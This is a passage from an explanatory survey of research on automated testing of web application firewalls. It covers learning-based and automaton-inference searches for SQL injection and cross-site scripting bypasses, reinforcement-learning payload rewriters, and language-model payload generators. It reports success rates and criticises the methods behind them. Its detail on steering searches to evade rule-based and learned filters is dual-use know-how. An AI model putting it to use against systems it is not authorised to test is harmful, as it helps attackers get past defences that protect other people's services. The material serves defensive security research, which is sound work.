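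Appelt and colleagues observe that the learning variants differ less when bypasses are more plentiful. They expected random generation to suffer most when a firewall detects a large share of attacks, because most random requests are then wasted. The proprietary firewall let through about 10,000 attacks per vulnerable parameter, ten times as many as ModSecurity. The researchers attribute this to its owner's customised rules, which were meant to reduce false alarms but also detected fewer attacks.

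The counts include every distinct string that gets through, even if two differ in only one slice, so ten times as many bypasses does not mean ten times as many holes. Appelt and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that similar bypasses help an analyst identify the fragments they share.

They also tried two existing tools, SqlMap and a testing tool from the security company Imperva. SqlMap sent about 3,270 attacks per parameter and Imperva's tool sent 19, and neither found any bypass on ModSecurity. On the proprietary firewall, both tools did best on a parameter that allowed 35 characters, where SqlMap found 66.5 bypasses on average and Imperva's tool found three. ML-Driven found all of those attacks and many more. This comparison is less even than the one with random generation, because ML-Driven could send far more requests and its grammar drew partly on SqlMap's attacks. Later comparisons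 are larger. *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (2026) tests seven attack generators, some built on language models, against ten firewalls.

These experiments had a time limit but no limit on requests. The real services took between 180 and 855 milliseconds to answer a request, depending on the operation, and Appelt and colleagues adjusted their timings to match. At those speeds, a tester who only sends requests can send about 35,000 to 167,000 in 500 minutes. A tester limited to a few thousand requests could not complete even one round of 4,000. But retraining takes time and no requests, so a limit on requests would remove one of ML-Driven's disadvantages against random generation.

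### When there are too few bypasses to learn from

The method breaks down on the two parameters limited to eight characters. Few attacks fit into eight characters, and fewer get past the firewall, so the training data for these parameters contained only 15 to 30 bypasses, against up to 6,000 blocked attacks. It typically contained several hundred bypasses for the parameters on which learning beat random generation.

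With 30 bypasses among about 6,000 tests, a tree that predicts "blocked" for everything is wrong only 0.5% of the time. Standard training favors a low error rate, so it tends to produce a similar tree. Such a tree gives nearly every attack the same low estimate, which again leaves the search little basis for choosing between them. ML-Driven also repeatedly stopped to retrain on data that had hardly changed, while random generation used the time to send more attacks. From 105 minutes on, random generation was significantly ahead of all three variants.

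Appelt and colleagues suggest retraining only when the data have improved enough and giving the rare bypasses more weight in training, but they leave both ideas for future work. In Li and colleagues' preliminary experiments, the grammars alone also produced too few bypasses, and too little variety among them, to train a capable classifier.

Learning from verdicts helps most when bypasses are rare enough that random testing wastes most of its requests, but common enough to supply examples. If a filter blocks everything the tester tries, the tester has no passing inputs to compare with the blocked ones.

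### Are path conditions a kind of coverage?

A list of path conditions seems to describe the firewall's behaviour, and Appelt and colleagues count them to see whether more bypasses lead to more attack patterns. In one run on the proprietary firewall, the first round produced a single path condition for bypasses that contained the SQL keyword "or". By the fifth round there were eight, and several covered bypasses that the first condition did not. In the same amount of time, the adaptive variant found nine patterns, while the broad variant found seven of those nine and the deep variant found five.

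The number of path conditions depends on the learner as well as the firewall. Appelt and colleagues also tried a random forest, which trains many trees and averages their predictions. On ModSecurity it found only slightly more bypasses than a single tree, because it took longer to train. After ten rounds, though, it had produced close to 200 path conditions, compared with about 50 for the single tree. Both learners were tested on the same firewall, so the larger number cannot mean that the forest had reached four times as much of it. Appelt and colleagues recommend the forest because path conditions can help an analyst repair the rules. But the number of path conditions is useful for comparing coverage only between runs that use the same learner and settings.

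### Inferring the rules as an automaton

*Back in Black* (Argyros, Stais and colleagues, 2016) instead used queries to reconstruct the filter's rule itself as a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one character at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Any regular expression can be converted into such a machine. The machine's current state holds all the information it needs about the characters it has already read.

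Argyros and Stais, in *Another Brick off The Wall*, demonstrate the method on a toy filter that blocks any string containing `<a`, with an alphabet of just those two characters. The learner sends the empty string, `<` and `a`. All three pass, so its first model has one state and lets everything through. That model is wrong, and a string that the filter blocks proves it. From this counterexample the learner works out that it should repeat its tests with an extra `a` on the end:

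| Start of string | Nothing added | `a` added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | passed | passed |
| `<` | passed | blocked |
| `<a` | blocked | blocked |

The rows differ, so the filter must be in a different state after each of these beginnings. If two beginnings have identical rows, the learner treats them as leading to the same state until a counterexample separates them. Longer strings such as `<<` and `<aa` repeat rows already in the table, and the learner stops with three states. Filling the table takes 11 distinct queries, not counting those used to find and analyse the counterexample.

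The cost grows quickly for real rules. For a filter with n states and an alphabet of k characters, the classical algorithm needs up to

n² × (k + 1) + n × log m

queries, where m is the length of the longest counterexample. The first term is large because the learner has to try every character from every state and repeat each trial with many endings. For one real firewall rule with 72 states, Argyros and Stais put the table at about 650,000 entries.

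Argyros and colleagues needed fewer queries because they grouped characters. In most states of a filter, a few characters matter and the rest all have the same effect. Their algorithm starts with characters grouped together and separates one only when a counterexample requires it. On 15 real rules from the ModSecurity and PHPIDS firewalls, with 7 to 179 states, it needed on average about 15 times fewer queries. The smallest rule took about 120 queries instead of 4,400. One rule with 135 states still took more than 430,000.

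In that experiment, the learner could check whether its model was correct and receive a counterexample if it was not. An outside tester can't do this, so Argyros and colleagues use an attack grammar instead. They compute an attack that the grammar can produce and that the current model of the filter would let through, then send it to the filter. If the filter also lets it through, the tester has found a bypass. If the filter blocks it, the model was wrong, and the blocked attack is the counterexample that improves it. The process ends without a bypass when the model blocks every attack in the grammar. Each check takes one query, however large the grammar is.

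When this process found no bypass, it recovered about 90% of a filter's states on average. Argyros and colleagues could calculate that share only because they had the real rules to compare with. They also used each filter's own rule as the grammar, to give the learner the information it needed, but it still recovered only 16 of the largest filter's 179 states. When they instead used a general SQL grammar, they found valid statements that passed all five firewalls they tried, four of them after only a few queries. They acknowledge that a bypass is trivial to find if the grammar is too broad.

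Automaton learning suits filters that match patterns because these filters have a limited number of states, all of which the learner can in principle find. Even when no attack succeeds, the tester still gets a model of the filter, whereas a failed random test shows only that the filter blocked those particular strings. Defenders can use the same technique on sanitizers, functions that rewrite dangerous input instead of blocking it. In *Verifying Sanitizer Correctness through Black-Box Learning*, Lathouwers, Everts and Huisman infer a model of a sanitizer to check whether it works correctly.

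A complete firewall is much harder to infer than one of its rules. Argyros and Stais report that the full PHPIDS rule set has more than 420,000 states. Firewalls may also rewrite a request before matching it, or consider a user's earlier requests, so the same string can receive different verdicts at different times. If a filter has a state that only one long, arbitrary string can reach, finding it may take an exponential number of queries.

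Argyros and colleagues expected that filters based on large-scale data analysis might need totally different models. A trained classifier adds up evidence from the whole input, and a small set of states may not be able to reproduce its decisions. ML-Driven does not require the filter to have such states, but it needs enough bypasses to learn from and a grammar to cut its attacks into slices.

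## What do clustering and reinforcement learning add?

ML-Driven needs bypasses to learn from. A tester who hasn't found any yet can still learn from the payloads the firewall has blocked if bypasses tend to resemble one another, because the most promising untested payloads are then those least like the blocked ones.

### Searching far from the failures

Adaptive random testing applies this idea. It picks tests partly at random, but makes each new test differ from those that have failed. *ART4SQLi* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) used it to look for SQL injection weaknesses on 29 pages of three deliberately vulnerable web applications. No firewall protected these pages, although some filtered the input themselves.

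The corpus contained 101,465 payloads, and about 0.5% of them worked on an average page. Working payloads were very similar to each other. The average distance between two of them was 15, compared with 66 between a working payload and a failed one, on a scale where identical payloads score 1. Those averages come from only ten working payloads per page.

ART4SQLi describes each payload by how often it contains each token, such as a keyword or a quotation mark, and gives rare tokens more weight. After each failure, it chooses the next payload in three steps:

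1. Draw ten untested payloads at random.
2. For each of the ten, find the distance to the most similar payload already tested.
3. Send the one for which that distance is greatest.

The search stops at the first success. It needed 26.7% fewer attempts than random testing on average, but took about 4% longer per payload. The reduction in attempts was smaller on pages where working payloads were common or extremely rare, such as 13% on a page where only 40 payloads worked.

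On one page, 1,604 of the payloads worked, so testing the payloads in a uniformly random order should reach a working one after about 63 attempts on average. Zhang and colleagues report 329 attempts for random testing and 264 for ART4SQLi. Both figures are much higher than 63, which makes the 26.7% hard to interpret.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Random Testing for XSS Vulnerability*, applied the same approach to cross-site scripting. Their tool, XSSART, had 6,128 payloads and used a headless browser as its oracle to check whether a planted script ran. On three vulnerable test applications and two real websites, it needed about 27% fewer attempts than ordinary fuzzing.

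### How RAT sorts the payloads

RAT, the firewall tester by Amouei and colleagues, also relies on bypasses being alike. It sorts a large corpus into clusters of similar payloads, then concentrates its requests on the clusters where it finds bypasses. The sorting takes place before the test and uses no requests:

1. **Cut each payload into fragments.** RAT splits the payload into tokens and treats every run of n neighbouring tokens, called an n-gram, as a fragment. With n = 2, the tokens A, B, C and D give the fragments AB, BC and CD.
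2. **Learn a vector for each fragment.** A small neural network learns to predict which fragments appear near a given one. Fragments that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar lists of numbers, or vectors.
3. **Group interchangeable fragments.** `1=1` and `"a"="a"` are both always true, so an attack can use either. RAT groups fragments whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.
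4. **Describe each payload by its groups.** A payload becomes a row of ones and zeros that records which groups it draws on.
5. **Compress the rows.** An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. RAT's middle layer has three numbers, which then stand for the payload.
6. **Divide the payloads into clusters.** The k-means algorithm assigns each payload to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.

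RAT's fragments are n-grams, so unlike ML-Driven it does not need a derivation tree to define them. N-grams longer than one token also preserve some of the order in a payload. Amouei and colleagues tried n = 1, 2 and 3 on samples of 25,000 payloads, with 1,000 requests per run. Single tokens did poorly. Pairs, which the later experiments used, did slightly better than triples overall, because triples produce more distinct fragments and the search needs more verdicts to learn about them all.

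Dividing the fragments into more clusters leaves fewer kinds in each, so the search learns faster inside them, but too many clusters scatter the bypasses. Amouei and colleagues tried every number from 25 to 50 and chose the one with the best silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. The best number was 46 for cross-site scripting and 25 for SQL injection. Since 25 was the lowest number they tried, an even smaller number might have scored better for SQL injection.

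Within each cluster, RAT also drops fragments that appear in almost all the payloads or almost none. It measures this with entropy:

E = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the cluster's payloads that contain the fragment. RAT drops a fragment if E is below 0.05, which means that it appears in fewer than about 0.6% of the payloads or more than about 99.4%. This filter matters far more for cross-site scripting than for SQL:

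| | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct fragments in the whole corpus | 185 | 113,408 |
| Average per cluster | 73 | 20,714 |
| Average per cluster after the filter | 69 | 933 |

To assess the clustering, Amouei and colleagues sent the whole corpus to two firewalls and checked which clusters contained bypasses. Only a few did, so a tester who finds those clusters can ignore most of the corpus. But the experiments do not compare RAT with the same search on an undivided corpus, so they do not show how much of its performance comes from clustering.

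### Choosing a payload within a cluster

RAT ranks the untested payloads in a cluster by how much they have in common with the blocked ones. Each fragment has a fixed weight:

weight = ln(N / k)

N is the number of payloads in the cluster and k is the number that contain the fragment. A common fragment turns up in many blocked payloads simply because it is common, so it gets a low weight. RAT then scores each untested payload:

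score = sum of (count in blocked payloads × weight) over the payload's fragments

The payload with the lowest score goes to the firewall next. Amouei and colleagues illustrate this with a cluster of four payloads and four fragments, in which the firewall has already blocked the first two payloads:

| | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload 1 (blocked) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Payload 2 (blocked) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
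| Payload 3 (untested) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Payload 4 (untested) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Count in blocked payloads | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 1.38 |

The first four rows show how many times each payload contains each fragment. Adding the two blocked rows gives the counts below them. The weight of f1 is ln(4/3), or about 0.28, because three of the four payloads contain it. The scores of the two untested payloads are:

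payload 3: (1 × 0.28) + (1 × 0.69) + (0 × 1.38) = 0.97

payload 4: (3 × 0.28) + (1 × 0.28) = 1.12

RAT therefore tries payload 3 next. Its most distinctive fragment, f4, adds nothing to the score because no blocked payload contained it. Payload 4 scores higher mainly because it contains f1, which occurred three times in the blocked payloads. A repeated fragment in an untested payload counts only once.

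If payload 3 passes, RAT clears all the fragments in that payload. The counts for f2, f3 and f4 go to zero at the next update and stay there, whatever the firewall blocks later. If the firewall blocks payload 3, RAT adds the payload's fragments to the counts and scores the remaining payload again.

This lets RAT start learning from its first blocked payload, but its model is cruder than ML-Driven's tree. The score adds up fragments individually, so it cannot represent a rule that blocks two distant fragments only when they appear together. One bypass also marks every fragment in the payload as allowed, including any that the firewall would block in another combination.

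### Choosing a cluster

Amouei and colleagues use reinforcement learning only to choose which cluster to search. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to prefer. In RAT, an action is a fixed number of attempts in one cluster. Each bypass adds 1 point to the action's total and each blocked attempt subtracts 0.5. RAT keeps an average of these totals for each cluster.

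It chooses between clusters with a rule called epsilon-greedy. With probability ε (epsilon) it picks a cluster at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the best average. The value of ε starts at 0.9 and falls after every action:

ε = 0.9 × e^(−0.005 × τ)

Here τ is the number of actions so far. After 100 actions ε is about 0.55, and after 500 it is about 0.07. Over a long run, the formula produces about 180 random choices in total, or roughly seven for each of the 25 SQL clusters. After that, RAT spends nearly all its requests on the clusters that have done best. Amouei and colleagues write that raising the constant 0.005 increases exploration, but in their formula it makes ε fall faster, which reduces exploration.

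The size of the penalty matters less than it may seem. If a share p of the attempts in a cluster pass, the average reward per attempt is:

p − 0.5 × (1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5

This reward rises with p, so ranking clusters by reward also ranks them by the share of attempts that pass. The penalty affects only comparisons with clusters that RAT has not yet tried. If untried clusters start at zero, for instance, any cluster where fewer than a third of attempts pass will rank below them, and RAT will switch away from it even when it is not choosing at random.

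Most reinforcement learning involves more than this. In *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) define a full problem by its possible states, the actions, the rewards, the way each action changes the state, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The program learns which action suits each state, and may accept a poor result now to reach a better state later. Link, one of the programs they retrained, builds a cross-site scripting payload step by step in this way.

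RAT chooses clusters using only actions and rewards, without a description of the current situation or any planning ahead. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play. Unlike a slot machine, a cluster can run out, because RAT never sends the same payload twice. A cluster with no bypasses left can keep a high average reward for a while because the average includes its earlier successes. *Ourboros* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) classifies RAT as a search-based method.

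### Finding bypasses that the researchers had already counted

Amouei and colleagues generated 2,417,720 SQL payloads from ML-Driven's grammar and 1,798,062 cross-site scripting payloads with an open-source fuzzer. They installed two open-source firewalls, ModSecurity and NAXSI, on their own machines and sent every payload to both. They sent each SQL payload to each firewall twice, once in the web address and once in a cookie, so the exhaustive test took about 13 million requests. The results showed exactly which payloads passed, which gave the researchers a ground truth to measure each method against.

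Bypasses were extremely rare. The table gives approximate numbers, because the paper reports rounded percentages, and shows how many a random sample of 30,000 payloads would contain on average:

| Attack, firewall and place | Share that passed | Number of bypasses | Expected in 30,000 random payloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, ModSecurity, web address | 0.007% | 169 | 2 |
| SQL, ModSecurity, cookie | 0.079% | 1,910 | 24 |
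| SQL, NAXSI, either place | 0.005% | 121 | 1.5 |
| Cross-site scripting, ModSecurity | 0.015% | 270 | 4.5 |
| Cross-site scripting, NAXSI | 0.004% | 72 | 1 |

In the first row, 30,000 requests cover 1.24% of the SQL corpus, and 1.24% of 169 is about 2. With the same number of requests, RAT found an average of 95.37% of the known SQL bypasses on ModSecurity and 100% on NAXSI, over 30 runs and both places. Its worst run found 83.53%. For cross-site scripting, RAT found every known bypass within 10,000 requests, while random testing found about 1%.

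ML-Driven found at most 48.51% of the known SQL bypasses on ModSecurity and 76.56% on NAXSI. Amouei and colleagues wrote their own version of it from the published description. Their budget of 30,000 requests was also small for ML-Driven, allowing only seven and a half of its usual 4,000-request rounds.

These percentages are the share of all bypasses in the corpus that a search has found. Testers can rarely measure this kind of coverage because it requires sending the whole corpus, and a tester who has done that no longer needs RAT. The experiment is useful because it shows how RAT might perform on other firewalls that can't be tested exhaustively. But RAT reorders a fixed list and never writes new payloads, so even "100%" covers only the bypasses in the corpus.

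The experiment also used the firewall's verdict as its only oracle. Amouei and colleagues sent the payloads to a dummy parameter with no vulnerable application behind it and counted any the firewall did not block as bypasses. They did not check whether those payloads would have worked on a database.

### The first bypass

For testers who only want to know whether a firewall can be bypassed at all, Amouei and colleagues counted the blocked attempts before the first bypass. They call these blocked attempts false positives, although the payloads are attacks. RAT chose clusters at random in these runs, so any advantage came from the clusters and the scoring of payloads, not from reinforcement learning.

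| SQL injection test | RAT | ART4SQLi | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity, web address | 142 | None found | None found |
| ModSecurity, cookie | 179 | 465 | None found |
| NAXSI, web address | 209 | None found | None found |
| NAXSI, cookie | 211 | None found | None found |
| Customised firewall | 7.57 | 4.64 | 4.93 |

"None found" means the method reached its attempt limit without finding a bypass. The first row shows how much the scoring can help. Only 0.007% of payloads pass there, so a random search would need about 14,000 attempts on average, roughly a hundred times as many as RAT.

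The last row shows the opposite result. Random testing reached a first bypass after an average of 4.93 blocked attempts, compared with 7.57 for RAT. The customised firewall in this test was a modified ModSecurity that protected a real education service. Amouei and colleagues suggest that its many weaknesses may explain the result. If a random payload is likely to pass within a few attempts, RAT can learn little before it succeeds, and it can lose time in a cluster with few bypasses.

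RAT did better on the same firewall when the goal was to find as many bypasses as possible. Over 30,000 SQL requests, it found one bypass per 2.83 requests, compared with one per 4.06 for ML-Driven and one per 13.56 for random testing.

For cross-site scripting, where the customised firewall was stricter, RAT also reached the first bypass sooner. It needed 38 blocked attempts on average, compared with 93 for random testing and 108 for XSSART. RAT needed 581 on ModSecurity and reached the limit on NAXSI without finding a bypass. XSSART found no bypass on either. Adaptive random testing had saved about a quarter of the attempts on vulnerable applications, but on the customised firewall it was not measurably better than random testing for either type of attack.

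Amouei and colleagues also acknowledge that RAT's results depend heavily on how comprehensive the corpus is, and that RAT alone can test only rule-based firewalls, not learned ones. They suggest combining it with a tool that alters payloads, but leave that to future work. In the paper, they describe RAT's code as public, but the project's page offers it only on request by email, so other researchers may have trouble repeating the experiments.

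### Rewriting payloads instead of choosing them

Newer testers that use reinforcement learning mostly drop the fixed list. They start with a payload and learn how to change it. This is closer to full reinforcement learning, because each change produces a new payload, and the best next change may depend on that payload. Rewards are also rarer, since a payload may need several changes before it passes.

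Lu and colleagues designed their tester to address this difficulty. It can change a SQL payload in 33 ways intended to preserve what the payload does. A language model converts the current payload and the firewall's verdict into numbers, which serve as the state. The basic reward still has the flag problem, because it is 10 if the payload passes and 0 if the firewall blocks it.

To give the search more to go on, Lu and colleagues first infer approximate rules from what blocked payloads have in common. They convert these rules into a neural network that estimates how likely the firewall is to block a payload. Each change then earns an extra reward equal to the drop in that estimate:

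reward = outcome + estimate before the change − estimate after it

They keep the total between 0 and 10. The inferred rules matched the firewall's verdicts about 85% of the time, and the neural network about 82%. Like ML-Driven's decision tree, the network can misdirect the search wherever its estimates are wrong.

The experiments include a control program that picks changes at random. The table compares it with DQN, a standard learning algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each possible change. Each figure is the share of starting payloads that the tester got past the firewall within 20 changes. The second column shows how many payloads each firewall missed before any changes.

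| Firewall | Original attacks missed | Random changes | DQN, basic reward | DQN, extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity, stricter setting | 0.05% | 1.31% | 0.85% | 1.38% |
| ModSecurity, looser setting | 24.89% | 55.14% | 53.80% | 59.05% |
| Ngx_Lua_Waf | 35.27% | 54.90% | 67.50% | 76.70% |
| Janusec | 51.01% | 80.00% | 75.10% | 89.20% |

With only the basic reward, DQN did worse than random changes on three of the four firewalls. With the extra reward, it did better on all four, but by less than four percentage points on both ModSecurity settings. Success rates were higher against firewalls that had missed more of the original attacks, so they depend strongly on how weak each firewall already was. On a separate set of 100 selected attacks, random changes succeeded 87% of the time against Ngx_Lua_Waf, compared with 85% for DQN with the extra reward.

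Lu and colleagues write that the set of available changes limits what the tester can achieve, and that learning only helps the tester approach that limit. They expect the differences between methods to shrink if testers can make unlimited changes. They also assume the tester can send any number of requests, which an outside tester usually cannot do.

Without the random control, a reader could easily credit the learning algorithm with results that came mostly from the list of changes. Such problems are common in research that applies deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to security. McFadden and colleagues checked 66 prominent papers for 11 methodological faults and found at least two in every paper, with an average of 5.8. Only 27 of the papers fully specified the states, actions, rewards and transitions, so other researchers could not be sure of reproducing the rest.

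The term "reinforcement learning" can also cover much simpler procedures. *GenXSS* (2025), a system that uses language models to generate cross-site scripting attacks and firewall rules, gives the name "reinforcement learning with human feedback" to revising prompts after errors and redundant results. Like RAT, it clusters attacks.

### Generating new payloads

Two other testers address the dependence on a fixed corpus. *WAFUzz* (Mao, Li and Yan, 2025) generates starting payloads from a grammar, then uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide how to change them. This method treats each series of changes as a path through a tree and spends more attempts on branches that have done well, while still trying others. Like RAT, it must choose between familiar and untried options, but it does so at every step instead of once per cluster. Mao and colleagues report that it cut the number of firewall queries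 by a factor of more than 22. They also report that 5.63% of their SQL injection payloads and 6.72% of their cross-site scripting payloads were invalid.

*AutoWAFuzzer* (2026) uses a language model to write payloads, a reinforcement learner to adjust the strategy, and a third program to imitate the firewall's feedback. A fourth retrieves current threat information, so the tester does not rely entirely on old training data. Its developers tested it on both rule-based and learned firewalls and report a higher bypass rate than earlier approaches achieved.

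A changed or newly generated payload may not work as an attack, a problem that a well-made corpus largely avoids. Lu and colleagues check their altered payloads by hand, which requires a separate database for each variant, and call for an automatic system. *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* automates this check by sending payloads to a vulnerable application with a real database. Between 60% and 64% of the payloads from its main system ran successfully, compared with 21% to 37% for the baseline systems.

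That system retrieves examples of known attacks and gives them to a language model, without reinforcement learning. Between 0% and 5.70% of its payloads passed the rule-based firewalls, so bypasses were uncommon there even with a modern language model. Across the experiments, generators that produced less varied payloads found more bypasses, but they did poorly if their first choice of payload failed. RAT's high initial ε guards against this risk by making it sample many clusters before it settles on a few.

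## What happens when the firewall is itself a trained classifier?

Most of the testers described so far targeted firewalls with written rules, and RAT on its own can test only that kind. Learned WAFs are the firewalls most like language-model filters, because developers train both on examples of what to block and what to allow.

A tester can try to reconstruct the written patterns of a rule-based WAF, as automaton learning does. A learned WAF has weights set during training instead of written patterns. Its boundary between blocked and passed payloads depends on the examples the developers collected, and nobody can look up a rule to explain why a particular payload was blocked or passed.

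A tester who can see the classifier's score can use it to guide the search. If one blocked payload scores 99% and another 70%, the second is closer to passing, whereas ML-Driven has to estimate that closeness from past verdicts. *AdvSQLi* (Qu, Ling and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes black-box tests that reveal a probability from those that reveal only the verdict. An outsider testing a commercial firewall usually gets only the verdict, but the owner may get more. Cloudflare's Enterprise customers who turn on attack scoring can read a score for each request, according to the developer documentation page *cf.waf.score*. Higher scores mean cleaner requests, but customers have to treat 100 separately because it means that Cloudflare did not score the request.

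The total score in OWASP CRS gives a search less guidance than a classifier's score does. Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023) explain in *ModSec-AdvLearn* that each matching rule adds between two and five points. The total therefore changes only when a rule starts or stops matching, whereas many small edits can change a classifier's score slightly.

### Following the score

*WAF-A-MoLE* (Demetrio, Valenza and colleagues, 2020) presents a tester that uses the classifier's visible score to guide its search. The tester starts with a payload that the classifier blocks, then rewrites it at random in ways intended to preserve its effect on the database. It keeps a rewritten version only if the score falls, and continues from the version with the lowest score. If rewriting that version doesn't lower the score further, the tester can go back to an earlier one. It stops when the score drops to the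 threshold.

Demetrio and colleagues tested their guided search on nine classifiers. One was WAF-Brain, an open-source neural network that predicts each character of a query from the five before it. Four others counted the tokens in a query, and the last four were versions of SQLiGoT, which represents a query as a graph of neighbouring tokens. Every test began with the same payload, which all nine classifiers scored as certain to be an attack. They compared one guided run with the best result from 100 runs that made the same kinds of changes without using the score.

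The guided search evaded all nine classifiers. Random changes quickly lowered WAF-Brain's score, and the token counters also did poorly against them, but the SQLiGoT classifiers withstood all 100 random runs. Yet two of the token counters had been more accurate than SQLiGoT on ordinary test data, classifying more than 98% of queries correctly, compared with 90.5% to 96.4% for the SQLiGoT versions.

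Demetrio and colleagues attribute the difference to what each classifier retains from the text. Token counts discard so much that attacks and harmless queries can end up with the same description. Their 40,000 training queries collapsed into 8,731 distinct samples for the token counters, compared with nearly 16,000 for SQLiGoT. If a classifier represents thousands of different strings identically, a tester who measures coverage by counting distinct strings will overestimate how many different inputs the classifier has received.

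The experiment used only one starting payload, and Demetrio and colleagues had to build their own training data because no suitable public collection existed. They also left out firewalls that combine rules with a classifier, which were already becoming common.

### Searching on verdicts alone

WAF-A-MoLE needs a score, but Qu and colleagues designed AdvSQLi to work with or without one. AdvSQLi parses a payload into a tree and uses a grammar to find equivalent replacements for parts of it. It then uses Monte Carlo tree search, as WAFUzz does, to decide which replacements to try.

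AdvSQLi was tested on WAF-Brain and two small neural networks trained for the experiment: a CNN, which looks for short local patterns, and an LSTM, which processes a request in order. Each was trained and tested on two public collections of requests. The table shows the share of initially blocked attacks that AdvSQLi got past each classifier, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on either 1% or 0.1% of harmless requests.

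| Classifier | Collection | Success at 1% false alarms | Success at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAF-Brain | HttpParams | 100% | 100% |
| WAF-Brain | Kaggle | 100% | 100% |
| CNN | HttpParams | 26.46% | 34.90% |
| CNN | Kaggle | 35.97% | 56.78% |
| LSTM | HttpParams | 23.62% | 26.03% |
| LSTM | Kaggle | 78.80% | 91.36% |

To get fewer false alarms, the firewall's owner has to set it to block only on stronger evidence, so an attacker can get a payload through with fewer changes. This is why the attack success rate rises from the third column to the fourth wherever it was below 100%.

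The data made an even larger difference. The LSTM was more than three times as easy to evade on the Kaggle collection as on HttpParams, although it classified about 99.5% of ordinary requests correctly on both. High accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier will withstand a search for inputs that evade it.

The 100% for WAF-Brain is less impressive because, at these thresholds, WAF-Brain missed between 31% and 92% of the attacks before anyone altered them. Qu and colleagues also tried a looser threshold, at which WAF-Brain missed at most 0.5% of unaltered attacks, and AdvSQLi still got past it at least 99.9% of the time.

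They then tested seven firewall products, six of them commercial, without access to any score. Success rates ranged from 9.55% on ModSecurity to 99.73% on a firewall from Amazon Web Services (AWS), depending partly on how they sent the request. On some products, choosing replacements at random did almost as well as the guided search. In one test on Cloudflare, random choice succeeded 35.60% of the time and the guided search 37.79%. On ModSecurity, the guided search had roughly twice the success rate of random choice in most tests.

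These product tests provide less evidence about learned WAFs than the vendors' names might suggest. For example, Qu and colleagues used Cloudflare's Pro plan. According to its documentation, Cloudflare now reserves the standard attack score for Enterprise customers, so the test probably did not include the classifier.

### Ten firewalls compared

*Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (May 2026) is a much larger comparison of learned and rule-based WAFs. Ali Karakoc and Birkan Yilmaz generated 240,000 payloads, of which about 200,000 were valid. They sent each valid one to ten firewalls and a database, for a total of 2.2 million tests.

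Two of the firewalls, WAF-Brain and CNN-WAF, were trained classifiers. Six were rule-based: the open-source firewalls ModSecurity and Coraza, each running the OWASP rules at paranoia levels 1, 2 and 3. The other two were commercial products from Cloudflare and AWS.

Karakoc and Yilmaz built two generators. RADAGAS retrieves known attacks and gives them to a language model as examples. They ran it with three models under 48 combinations of settings, and these runs produced all 240,000 payloads. In RefleXQLi, one model plans and writes a payload in steps while a second model criticises it, for up to three attempts. They compared both generators with three baselines: an imitation of SqlMap that draws on its stock payloads, a rebuilt version of an earlier generator called GenSQLi, and GPT-4o without examples. Each baseline produced 5,000 payloads.

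The table shows the share of payloads that passed each firewall. It includes results for the rule-based firewalls only at paranoia level 1, because at most 2.1% of any generator's payloads passed at the higher levels.

| Generator | WAF-Brain | CNN-WAF | ModSecurity | Coraza | Cloudflare | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAGAS, GPT-4o | 74.56% | 61.72% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 49.50% | 0.00% |
| RADAGAS, DeepSeek-R1 | 92.49% | 78.39% | 0.28% | 0.16% | 10.18% | 0.42% |
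| RADAGAS, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.20% | 80.48% | 0.06% | 0.04% | 14.70% | 4.98% |
| RefleXQLi, GPT-4o | 85.77% | 70.01% | 5.70% | 0.67% | 10.39% | 33.00% |
| GenSQLi, GPT-4o | 56.98% | 57.40% | 16.26% | 14.74% | 20.58% | 16.18% |
| SqlMap imitation | 38.18% | 50.72% | 12.94% | 11.54% | 13.70% | 14.96% |
| GPT-4o alone | 60.28% | 51.16% | 0.54% | 0.32% | 7.28% | 0.92% |

The best generators got 92.49% and 80.48% of their payloads past the two learned firewalls, while the new systems rarely got payloads past ModSecurity or Coraza. All three language models were more than a year old when the comparison appeared, so these rates do not measure what current models could do.

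The two learned WAFs let through 38% and 51% of SqlMap's stock payloads, which any firewall should recognize, but this does not establish that written rules are much safer than trained classifiers. Karakoc and Yilmaz describe both WAFs as research prototypes trained on public data and say that commercial classifiers may do better. They also did not set the ten firewalls to the same false-alarm rate, and a firewall can always block more attacks by also blocking more legitimate requests.

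The low rates on ModSecurity also depended on the starting payloads. In a further experiment, Karakoc and Yilmaz started RefleXQLi with 11 payloads from the GenSQLi paper. Half of its output (50.19%) passed ModSecurity at level 1, but none passed at level 2 or 3. Only 0.02% passed Coraza at level 1, although Coraza ran the same version of the OWASP rules. The comparison does not explain this gap.

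Floris and colleagues offer a fairer comparison of hand-set and learned decisions, because they kept the rules and the false-alarm rate the same. They took ModSecurity's 62 rules for SQL injection and trained models to decide how much each rule should count. Then they ran WAF-A-MoLE against each version, with every threshold set to allow 1% false alarms. On one of their two datasets, the detection rates were:

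| How the rules are combined | Ordinary attacks detected | WAF-A-MoLE attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights, best paranoia level | 66.82% | 45.86% |
| Random forest | 87.00% | 64.30% |
| Random forest, also trained on WAF-A-MoLE attacks | 87.22% | 84.90% |

Here the learned version was better in both columns, even without special training. The last row shows the effect of training on attacks from a known tool, since the same program generated the training and test attacks. Floris and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks can still get through.

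### Payloads that pass but do not run

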